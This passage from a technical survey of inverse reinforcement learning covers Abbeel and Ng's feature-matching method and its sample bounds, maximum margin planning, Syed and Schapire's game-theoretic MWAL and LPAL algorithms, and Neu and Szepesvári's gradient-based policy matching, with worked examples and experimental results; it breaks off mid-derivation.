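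It may still be off to one side, but not by more than D = √k/(1 − γ), because each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By similar triangles, the line from m to μ_new passes μ_E at a distance d′ of at most

d′ ≤ d · D / √(D² + d²)

So while d is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The theorem follows from counting the rounds needed to reduce d from D, its largest possible starting value, to ε. The max-margin version meets the same bound because it uses the closest of all mixtures, which is at least as close as any point on that line.

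With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this count comes to about 8.6 million rounds, partly because the counting is loose. Squaring and inverting the inequality gives 1/d′² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D², so after n rounds the distance is at most D/√n. This removes the logarithm, and 640,000 rounds are enough. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues obtained the same improvement in order of magnitude from the standard analysis of the Frank–Wolfe method.

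### How many demonstrations it needs

So far the learner has known μ_E exactly. In practice it averages over m recorded trajectories. According to Theorem 2, the learner matches the expert to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every allowed reward and in the same order of rounds, if

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

The proof allows an error of ε/2 in the estimate of μ_E and uses the other ε/2 as the margin at which the algorithm stops. Multiplying each feature's discounted total by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent quantities in that range is off by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). Adding these probabilities over the k features bounds the chance that any of the averages is off by more than τ. If every entry of the estimate is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole vector is within ε/2.

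For k = 64, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about ten million trajectories. The largest possible value is 100, so an ε of 1 is not an extremely strict tolerance.

The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for any environment, any expert and any linear reward within the limits. This number depends only on the number of features, the discount factor and the required accuracy, not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, a point emphasized in lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's paper. But the theorem gives no minimum, so it is not evidence that a learner with a hundred demonstrations will fail. The proof covers the worst case, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for features that swing between their extremes from one trajectory to the next, and the argument holds even if an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the learner's errors.

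In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) showed how loose the 2004 bound is. They measured the learner's loss as a fraction of the gap between an optimal policy and a random one. In small grid worlds, the bound required 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 and 1,624,056 for a loss of at most 0.1. They call such bounds "highly impractical" for deciding when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

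Brown and Niekum applied the projection algorithm to 200 random 9 × 9 grids. A Hoeffding-type bound that Syed and Schapire published after Abbeel and Ng's paper needed 23,146 demonstrations to give the guarantee that Brown and Niekum's own method could give from one. Their method needs fewer because it considers only rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations, which requires a model of how the expert chooses actions. The true loss exceeded the 95% version of their bound in 2% of cases.

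They also show that a smaller distance does not always mean a better policy. In a driving simulator, they recorded one demonstration that changed lanes at random and never hit another car. They compared it with a policy that drove safely but preferred the right lane, and with one that stayed on the road but tried to hit cars. Their worst-case bound, the largest gap in any feature, was 5.51 for the safe policy and 4.11 for the dangerous one. The car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, so differences in lane use dominated the comparison. The bound was valid for both policies but too loose to rank them. Such comparisons also depend on how the designer scales each feature.

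### The grid world experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of 16 × 16. Each region had one indicator feature. The reward was constant within each region. It was zero in about nine regions out of ten, and the others received random positive weights. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99.

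When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds over the 30 rounds plotted. The projection version did slightly better on average over 40 runs. This is mildly surprising, since the max-margin version can use every earlier policy to find the closest mixture.

The other experiment varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and compared IRL with three forms of behavioural cloning. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell that the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule across each region. One always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies.

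IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the clones needed. The region-based clones did better than the cell-by-cell clone at first but never reached the expert's level, because a good route requires different actions in different parts of a region. When Abbeel and Ng gave the IRL learner the set of regions with non-zero rewards, it needed still fewer demonstrations.

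The comparison favoured IRL, however. The learner knew the transition probabilities, which the clones did not use, and its features matched the regions of constant reward exactly. Its score was also the value of the best policy in its list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The clones were also crude, since a method that learns each of the 16,384 cells separately is bound to need a lot of data. The experiment supports the claim that a simple reward can take fewer demonstrations to learn than a complicated policy, but a clone that generalised sensibly between neighbouring cells would have been a stronger baseline.

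### The driving simulator

The second test used a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Five features recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten more gave the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, and "nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" meant leaving the road only to avoid cars in the right lane, and "right lane nasty" meant driving beside the road and coming back to hit them. "Middle lane" meant staying in the middle and ignoring the other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

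The table gives some of their figures for the demonstrator and the learned policy. The collision and lane columns are shares of driving time, and the last column is the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

| Style | Collisions (demonstrated / learned) | Right lane (demonstrated / learned) | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
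| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.009 |

The collision rates were close throughout. Lane use matched less well in the nasty style, where the learned policy spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator 47%. The learned policy also hit cars slightly more often than the demonstrator, so it may have met the stated aim of that style better.

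The learned weights are more informative than the theory gives reason to expect. The demonstrations of "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" had the same collision rate, 6%, but the driver was aiming at other cars in the first and merely ignoring them in the second. The weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first and almost zero for the second, where the weight on the middle lane, 0.813, is by far the largest. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that nothing guarantees this.

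The demonstrator drove without a specified reward function, so Abbeel and Ng had no true reward against which to measure the policies' performance. They could report only that the policies qualitatively reproduced each driving style and had feature expectations similar to the demonstrator's. They also selected the policies by inspection, so the result depended partly on human judgement.

### Using the learned weights on robots

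The guarantees apply to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, but later applications, including helicopter flight and the two below, reused the inferred weights in new surroundings. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred from a few demonstrated trajectories how a robotic car should trade off the costs of different paths through a parking lot. According to the slides on Abbeel and Ng's work, these costs include sharp curves and closeness to obstacles, and the car learns in one parking lot and drives in another.

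In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot called LittleDog to cross rough ground. Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate a good position for every footstep, so they asked only for one path for the robot's body across an easy training terrain and corrections to 20 badly placed steps. They turned both kinds of advice into constraints on a single set of reward weights and allowed some violations because the advice might be wrong.

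Collecting the data took about ten minutes. The robot crossed a much harder test terrain in 35 seconds with the learned weights and fell without them. With the footstep corrections alone, it took 46 seconds by a roundabout route, and with the body path alone, it fell. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts did significantly better than the learned one.

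## Maximum margin planning and the game-theoretic algorithm (2006 and 2007)

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns a list or a mixture of policies, and if the expert is bad, a learner that follows the mixture does about as badly. Two later methods each addressed one of these problems. Maximum margin planning looks for a single reward whose optimal policy reproduces the demonstrations and also works on new terrain. The game-theoretic algorithm looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert and, where possible, better.

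### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on outdoor robots. Such a robot has a perception system that describes each patch of ground by features such as slope or vegetation, and a planner that finds the path across a map with the lowest total cost (negative reward). Engineers usually set by hand how the features determine the costs. Ratliff and colleagues learned this relationship from example paths. Each example has its own map, start and goal, but all share one set of feature weights, so the planner can use the weights on a map without demonstrations.

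They treated this as structured prediction, a kind of supervised learning in which the output has many interdependent parts. Here the output is a whole path or policy. The designer first chooses a loss L(π), which measures how far a policy π departs from the demonstration. It must be a sum over the state-action pairs that π visits. For paths, a natural choice is the number of cells that the learner enters and the teacher did not. For one demonstration with feature expectations μ_E, the problem is then to

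minimise ½‖w‖² + Cζ

subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

Without ζ, the constraint requires the demonstration to outscore every other policy by at least that policy's loss. A path that strays from the teacher's by one cell may score almost as well, but a path through entirely different cells must score much worse. The slack ζ permits violations, with a penalty set by C. With several demonstrations, each has its own constraints and slack, and the objective averages the slacks.

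A reward of zero gives every policy the same score, so it violates the constraint for any policy with a positive loss. A fixed positive margin would also rule out the zero reward, but it would require as much separation from a near-copy of the demonstration as from a terrible path.

In the two-state example, where the expert goes to B and stays there, let the loss be the discounted number of steps on which a policy's action differs from the expert's. Staying in A has a loss of 10, and moving at every step has a loss of 4.74. With no slack, both constraints reduce to w_B − w_A ≥ 1.11, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (−0.56, 0.56). As with Ng and Russell's linear program, the designer sets the scale of the weights, since doubling the loss doubles them.

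### Planning with a bonus for mistakes

The constraints cover every policy, but only the most violated one matters. The slack is therefore equal to the largest violation, and substituting it gives a function of the weights alone:

c(w) = max_π [w·μ(π) + L(π)] − w·μ_E + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The maximisation is an ordinary planning problem with the reward w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a), where l(s, a) is the loss for that state-action pair. This is called loss-augmented planning. It gives the planner a bonus for departing from the demonstration. If the demonstration still comes out best, it wins by the required margin.

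The function c is convex but has kinks where the best policy changes, so Ratliff and colleagues used the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to such functions. If π* is the policy that loss-augmented planning finds, the update is

w ← w + α(μ_E − μ(π*) − λw)

where α is the step size. The update raises the weights of features that the demonstration has more of than π* and lowers the others. In the example, starting from zero weights, the bonus alone sends the planner to "stay in A", with feature expectations (10, 0). With α = 0.1 the new weights are (−0.9, 0.9). The demonstration now wins despite the bonus, so for the moment only the penalty changes the weights. It shrinks them until the gap between w_B and w_A falls below 1.11. Another policy then wins with its bonus, and the next update widens the gap again.

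The weights that minimise c are never zero in this example, however large the penalty. The best gap is 1.11 for λ up to 16.2, and 18/λ above that. But Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute values made the whole reward zero at λ = 2.

The problem can also be written as a single quadratic program, with a number of constraints proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Solving that program is at least as hard as solving a linear program for one MDP. The subgradient method can instead use whatever planner is fastest for the problem. With a small constant step size, it approaches the minimum quickly but stops some distance away. If the steps shrink as 1/t, it reaches the minimum, but more slowly.

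Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a robot that receives n maps one after another and sees the correct path only after planning its own. If some weights satisfy all the margins, the robot's total loss grows no faster than roughly √(n ln n), so its average loss per map tends to zero. This bound does not depend on the size of the maps, though they note that it would without the scaled margin.

### The route-planning experiments

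The tests used maps divided into cells, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells and A* search, a fast pathfinding method, as the planner. For the first test, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and added smoothed versions, so that a cell's features also reflected its surroundings. They demonstrated a single path in one region. When that path followed a road, the planner followed roads in a separate region, and when it went through the trees instead, the planner kept to the trees there too. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)* describes the second demonstration as moving "clandestinely" under cover.

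The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter. In regions held out from training, the learned paths often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first was a form of behavioural cloning, a classifier that predicted which neighbouring cell to enter next. It got 70 to 85% of individual steps right, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly. For the second, a trainer marked areas of low, medium and high cost by hand and fitted a cost function to the labels. The trainer knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The maps from this second method looked right, but the paths were significantly worse.

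The hand-labelling result is the more interesting of the two because it supports the premise that people can show the behaviour they want more reliably than they can state its costs. The classifier was a weaker baseline, since it had only local features and the distance and direction to the goal, and Ratliff and colleagues found it difficult to design good features for it. Most of the evidence is sample paths on a few maps.

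A weighted sum of given features can be too simple for real terrain. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) extended the method to build new features during training by fitting simple classifiers or regressions, and applied it to outdoor navigation and legged robots. A later family of methods, LEARCH ("learning to search"), also learns nonlinear costs. Arora and Doshi describe each round as raising the cost where the planned path departs from the demonstrated one, lowering it along the demonstrated path, and generalising these changes to similar terrain.

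### When no reward makes the expert clearly best

Maximum margin planning is meant to reproduce behaviour, and Ratliff and colleagues took no position on whether the teacher maximises a reward. But the method requires a reward under which the demonstration scores clearly higher than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that there is often no such reward, either because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the planner's model leaves out something that influenced the choice. Their alternative assigns probabilities to all paths and does not need such a reward.

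The expert who moves at every step in the two-state example illustrates the objection. Staying in A now has a loss of 10, and going to B and staying there has a loss of 9. No weights make this expert uniquely best, so the slack cannot be zero. For small λ, the program gives w_B − w_A = 0.11, a slight preference for B.

That preference comes from the loss function, because the alternative that ends in B has the smaller loss. If the designer raises the loss for wrongly staying in B from 1 per step to 1.11, both alternatives have a loss of 10 and the best weights are zero. At 2 per step, the gap becomes −0.89 and the learner prefers A. So the scaled margin excludes the zero reward only when some reward can separate the demonstration from the alternatives. When the expert is imperfect, the designer's choice of loss can determine what the learner values.

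### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) started from the other weakness of the 2004 method, that its learner does little better than a poor expert. Matching feature expectations is necessary if the reward could be any linear combination of the features. But the designer often knows more than that, for example that collisions are bad and that, other things being equal, speed is good.

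Syed and Schapire build this knowledge into the features. The designer defines each feature so that a higher value is never worse, for example by scoring the absence of a collision. The true weights are then non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1. The set of such weight vectors is called the simplex. Features may range from −1 to 1.

Let Δ_i(π) be the learner's lead over the expert on feature i, that is, the difference between their feature expectations. The learner chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, and an imagined opponent chooses the weights. The learner's payoff is its lead in value, which the opponent tries to make as small as possible. The game is zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Its value is

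v* = max_π min_w Σ_i w_iΔ_i(π) = max_π min_i Δ_i(π)

The second equality holds because the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the learner's weakest feature.

The value v* is never negative, because the learner could copy the expert. If it is positive, some policy beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every reward the designer considers possible.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

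A linear program can solve a small zero-sum game, but this one has a column for every policy with one fixed action per state, which is far too many to list. Yoav Freund and Schapire had already developed a method for very large games, and Syed and Schapire adapted it under the name MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). It starts with W_i = 1 for each of the k features and repeats three steps for T rounds:

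1. Divide the W_i by their sum to obtain the weights w.
2. Find an optimal policy π for the reward w·φ and compute its leads Δ_i(π).
3. Multiply each W_i by β^G_i, where G_i = ((1 − γ)Δ_i(π) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

The formula for G_i rescales the lead to between 0 and 1. Since β is less than 1, a feature with a large lead loses weight relative to one on which the learner lags, so the lagging feature counts for more when the learner chooses the next policy. At the end, the learner picks one of the T policies uniformly at random and follows it throughout.

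This works because the planner always replies to known weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first, so in every round the planner's policy leads by at least v* under the current weights. The multiplicative update guarantees that the average of these leads exceeds the average lead on the weakest feature by at most on the order of √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ). The final mixture therefore leads by nearly v* on every feature.

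Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with high probability,

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε, if T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

where ε′ is a third of ε when planning is exact, the demonstrations are long enough and the features can express the true reward. A second condition, on the number of demonstrations, also has to hold.

The number of rounds depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas the 2004 bound is proportional to k log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, going from 64 features to 6,400 roughly doubles the MWAL bound and multiplies the older one by about 150. At 64 features, Syed and Schapire's formula gives 1.7 million rounds, which is fewer than the 8.6 million from the 2004 theorem but more than the 640,000 from the sharper analysis of the projection method. In these analyses, both methods need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

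The new theorem also requires fewer demonstrations, about 1.4 million instead of ten million for the same 64 features and a 5% chance of failure. Syed and Schapire did not count this as an advantage of MWAL, because they believed their analysis would apply to the projection method too.

Neu and Szepesvári (2008) show in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that MWAL is close to maximum margin planning. Without the loss and the penalty, the subgradient method for maximum margin planning adds a multiple of μ_E − μ(π) to the weights. MWAL multiplies each weight by the exponential of a multiple of the same difference, which keeps the weights positive. They also report that the step size for which Syed and Schapire proved their bound did not perform very well in preliminary tests.

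### Beating a poor expert

The example of the expert who moves at every step can show how useful it is to know the signs. We can give the two-state example two features. The first is 1 in B and 0 in A, and the second, for effort, is −1 whenever the agent moves and 0 otherwise. The designer assumes that being in B is good and that moving is bad.

| Behaviour from A | Total for B | Total for effort | Value if w = (0.8, 0.2) | Value if w = (0.2, −0.8) |
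|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B, then stay | 9 | −1 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Stay in A forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at every step (the expert) | 4.74 | −10 | 1.8 | 8.9 |

A learner that matches feature expectations must also move at every step, because only that gives an effort total of −10. MWAL starts with weights of 0.5 each, and the best policy for those weights goes to B and stays. This policy's total exceeds the expert's by 4.26 on the first feature and by 9 on the second. With T = 100, the update changes the weights only to 0.503 and 0.497, and the next policy is the same. No policy can exceed the expert by more than 4.26 on the first feature, so v* is 4.26. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the learner earns 7.0 and the expert 1.8.

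Now suppose the designer has the second sign wrong. The expert paces back and forth for exercise, and the true weights are (0.2, −0.8). Moving at every step is then optimal and worth 8.9. MWAL receives the same demonstrations and features as before, so its policy is again to go to B and stay, which earns 2.6. The theorem does not apply, because the true weights lie outside the simplex. The calculated lead is 4.26 in both cases, so the algorithm's output would not alert the designer to the mistake.

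Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the sign of its weight is uncertain. In the example, the learner must then make the same number of moves as the expert, so it copies the expert exactly. In general, if the learner exceeds the expert on a feature, it falls short by the same amount on the negative, so one such pair is enough to make v* zero. Including the negative of every feature, plus one feature that is always zero, gives the same class of rewards as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

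### The driving tests

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator similar to Abbeel and Ng's. Three features rewarded speed, the absence of collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
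|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts, faults included, and MWAL improved on both. The last row comes from a version that sets μ_E to zero and so maximises the learner's worst feature total. Its figures match those of the MWAL policy learned from the bad expert, which suggests that this policy came mostly from the designer's signs and little from the bad demonstrations. The fast expert did contribute something, since the learner kept up its speed.

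Without an expert, the result also depends on where each feature's zero is set. In the two-state example, this version would stay in A, because any move makes the effort total negative. If the feature were instead 1 for each step without a move, this version would go to B. With an expert, the choice of zero makes no difference, because it cancels out of the leads.

### A linear program with a single policy

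MWAL still plans once per round and returns a mixture of policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the same game in one step by treating the occupancy measure d(s, a) as the unknown. Their program, LPAL, is to

maximise b

subject to Σ_{s,a} d(s, a)φ_i(s, a) − μ_{E,i} ≥ b for every feature i

Σ_a d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s|s′, a)d(s′, a) for every state s

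and d(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ_{E,i} is the expert's total for feature i and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first constraint makes b the learner's smallest lead, so the maximum of b is v*. The second requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted transitions into it. Every non-negative d that satisfies the second constraint is the occupancy measure of a single policy, which picks each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

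In the example with two features, the solution is d(A, move) = 1 and d(B, stay) = 9, with all other entries zero and b = 4.26. The learner moves in A and stays in B.

Syed and colleagues measured how long both algorithms took on grid worlds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's. On a 256 × 256 grid with 64 features, LPAL took 589 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,470. The relative difference was much larger with more features. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, one per cell, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds.

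LPAL produced worse policies when the expert was poor. In another driving test, each of three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre for the other two. The table gives average values over 10,000 randomly drawn sets of true weights.

| Expert optimal for | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

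The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but Syed and colleagues point out that LPAL chooses poorly when several policies are better than the expert. If the expert already drives at top speed, no policy can be faster, so v* is zero. Any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features, including the expert's own, then solves the linear program. MWAL probably does better because its weights are always positive, so its planner avoids a collision whenever it can do so without doing worse on another feature.

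### Later versions

Assuming the signs is a crude way to use prior knowledge. Ratliff and colleagues had suggested penalising the distance of the weights from a prior guess instead of from zero. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, add a similar penalty to the game, for departing from a prior guess of the cost. Without the penalty, their problem reduces to the earlier game. Earlier versions of the game assume that the true cost is a weighted average of known cost functions, and Junca and Leiva note that suitable ones are generally difficult to find.

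Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, apply the idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on questions with expert answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and the model needs to produce only one. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains the model to make the expert's answers as likely as possible. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for scoring answers belongs to a known, finite set. They prove that maximising likelihood can fail under this assumption and give a method, similar to Syed and Schapire's, that succeeds. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and does not depend on the number of possible answers. If the expert's answers are always optimal, the number of examples grows as 1/ε, compared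 with 1/ε² in Syed and Schapire's analysis.

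## Neu and Szepesvári's gradient method (2007)

Feature matching, maximum margin planning and the game-theoretic algorithm all compare policies by their totals over a whole run. Neu and Szepesvári returned to the expert's individual choices, which behavioural cloning also uses. Behavioural cloning can choose any policy in a given family, but their learner can choose only policies produced by planning, so it has to find a reward under which a near-optimal planner makes the same choices as the expert. They later named the method policy matching.

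### The loss and the policies it ranges over

The loss is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities:

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s) (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²

Here ρ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s. A disagreement is therefore weighted in proportion to how often the expert visits the state, regardless of how much it would reduce the reward. The learner estimates ρ_E and π_E from counts in the demonstrations.

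If any policy were allowed, the learner could bring the estimated loss to zero by copying the observed action frequencies. That would be a form of behavioural cloning, with no guidance for states missing from the demonstrations. Neu and Szepesvári instead take a reward r_θ with adjustable parameters θ, compute its optimal action values Q*_θ, and turn these into a Boltzmann policy:

π_θ(a|s) = exp(βQ*_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_θ(s, b))

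The problem is to find the θ that minimizes J(π_θ). For linear rewards, θ is the weight vector w from the earlier sections, but the method also works for other rewards whose derivatives in θ are bounded.

In the three-state example, planning lets the learner apply what it infers from the expert's behavior to a state the expert never visited. The expert starts in A, goes to B and stays there, so it never visits C. With one reward per state, β = 1 and all rewards initially zero, the learner picks each destination with probability 1/3. One gradient step of size 1 changes the rewards of A, B and C to (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2). This raises the probability of going to B to 46% in all three states, including C. The learner still cannot determine whether the expert prefers A or C, and their rewards are equal only because they started equal.

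### Why a Boltzmann policy

Gradient descent would not work with an exactly optimal policy. In the two-state example, the optimal choice switches abruptly from A to B when B's reward r_B overtakes A's reward r_A. Everywhere else, a small change in the rewards does not change the policy, so the slope of the loss is zero and does not show how to adjust the rewards.

The Boltzmann policy changes smoothly. Both states offer the same two destinations, so their optimal values differ only by their immediate rewards, and the action values differ by 0.9(r_B − r_A). The probability of going to B is then the same in both states:

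p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9β(r_B − r_A)))

This also rules out the zero reward as a solution in this example. It gives p = 1/2 and a loss of 0.5, and any reward that favours B gives a lower loss.

The scale of the rewards remains arbitrary, since doubling β has the same effect on the policy as doubling every reward. In this example there isn't a best reward, because the expert always goes to B and p only approaches 1 as the gap between the rewards grows. So the size of the learned rewards depends on when the algorithm stops.

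Neu and Szepesvári assume an optimal expert and use the Boltzmann policy because it is smooth. The policy can also model the expert's mistakes, and Ng and Russell's algorithms had no such model. If the expert goes to B with probability 0.8 from either state, a reward gap of 1.54 gives a Boltzmann policy with exactly that probability. The learner can then plan optimally for the same rewards and always go to B, and this improvement on the expert does not count against the reward.

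The model does not cover every kind of mistake. The expert that moves at every step goes to B from A and to A from B, but a planner with these two rewards goes to B with the same probability p from both states. If the expert spends half its time in each state, the loss is (1 − p)² + p², which is smallest at p = 1/2, so the learner ends up with equal rewards and a policy that chooses at random.

### The derivative of the optimal action values

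Gradient descent needs to know how π_θ changes with θ, and the difficult part is how Q*_θ changes. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, and a maximum has kinks. In the two-state example,

Q*(A, move) = r_A + 9r_B if r_B ≥ r_A

Q*(A, move) = 9.1r_A + 0.9r_B if r_A ≥ r_B

The two formulas agree when r_A = r_B, but their slopes differ because the agent moves to B and stays there in the first case, and goes straight back to A in the second. For linear rewards, Q* is the maximum of many such linear functions, one for each policy with a fixed action per state. It has kinks only where the best policy changes.

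Neu and Szepesvári prove in their Proposition 4 that such kinks are rare for any reward with bounded derivatives. They first show that Q* is Lipschitz in θ, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. Suppose the reward changes by at most R times the change in θ, and some guess for Q* changes by at most L times the change in θ. One pass through the Bellman equation produces a new guess that changes by at most R + γL times the change in θ, because taking a maximum never enlarges a difference. Starting from a guess of zero, repeated passes give bounds of R, R + γR, R + γR + γ²R and so on, so Q* changes by at most R/(1 − γ) times the change in θ. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so a parameter vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution lands on a kink with probability zero.

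The second part says what the derivative is. Write ψ(s, a) for the vector of derivatives of Q*(s, a) with respect to the parameters. Except on that set of measure zero,

ψ(s, a) = ∂r_θ(s, a)/∂θ + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) Σ_b π(b|s′) ψ(s′, b)

where π is any optimal policy for r_θ. This is the equation for the action values of a fixed policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. It contains no maximum, so it is linear, and the learner can solve it separately for each parameter with ordinary policy evaluation.

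The equation has no term for the change in the optimal policy. Unless actions are tied for best, a small change in the reward leaves the same actions optimal and changes only the rewards received for them.

For a linear reward, the derivative of r_θ(s, a) is the feature vector φ(s, a), so the solution ψ(s, a) is the feature expectations of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In the two-state example with r_B > r_A, ψ(A, move) is (1, 9), which matches the coefficients of r_A + 9r_B.

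Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare solving this equation by iteration with what they call an approximation, which assumes that a small change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The approximation gives a formula with a matrix inverse, which they find to be about as accurate as iteration. This is expected, because the formula is the exact solution of the same equation.

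### Subdifferentials and ties

Every pass through the Bellman equation takes a maximum, which can introduce kinks, so Neu and Szepesvári use subdifferentials to prove the derivative formula. A subgradient of a function at a point is the slope of a line that meets the function's graph there and stays below it, up to an error that vanishes faster than the distance from the point. The subdifferential is the set of all subgradients at that point. For example, every slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient of max(x, 0) at x = 0.

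When one of several functions attains their maximum at a point, any subgradient of that function there is also a subgradient of the maximum. Adding subgradients with non-negative weights gives a subgradient of the same weighted sum of the functions. Each pass through the Bellman equation uses only maxima and such weighted sums, so it turns subgradients of one estimate of Q* into subgradients of the next. In the limit, the solution ψ is a subgradient of Q*. Where Q* is differentiable, its derivative is its only subgradient, so ψ equals that derivative.

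In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim reached the same result through Ng and Russell's optimality condition. The condition divides the space of rewards into regions, and the same policy is optimal throughout each region. Q* is differentiable except possibly on the boundaries between regions.

Such points may be rare, but θ = 0 is an obvious place to start, and every policy is optimal there. The equation then has a different solution for each choice of π. In the two-state example, choosing uniformly between the actions gives the correct slope for the Boltzmann policy, while "stay in both states" gives a slope ten times too large. Both solutions are valid subgradients of Q*, but the policy depends on differences between action values, and the difference between two subgradients need not be the slope of the difference between the values. Neu and Szepesvári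 specify a uniform choice among optimal actions in their 2008 version. Starting from random parameters would also avoid the problem.

Another solution is to remove the kinks. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum over actions with a smooth function such as (1/k) log Σ_a exp(kQ(s, a)), which is always somewhat larger than the true maximum and approaches it as k grows. The action values then have a derivative everywhere, but they are slightly inaccurate. A related change gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the optimal values are differentiable in the reward for any positive bonus weight.

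### From action values to the gradient of the loss

The rest is the chain rule. Differentiating the Boltzmann policy gives

∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θ = βπ_θ(a|s) (ψ(s, a) − Σ_b π_θ(b|s)ψ(s, b))

For a linear reward, raising a feature's weight makes an action more likely if that action leads to more of the feature than the policy's actions do on average in that state. If all actions lead to the same amount, the weight has no effect on the choice.

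The gradient of the loss is then

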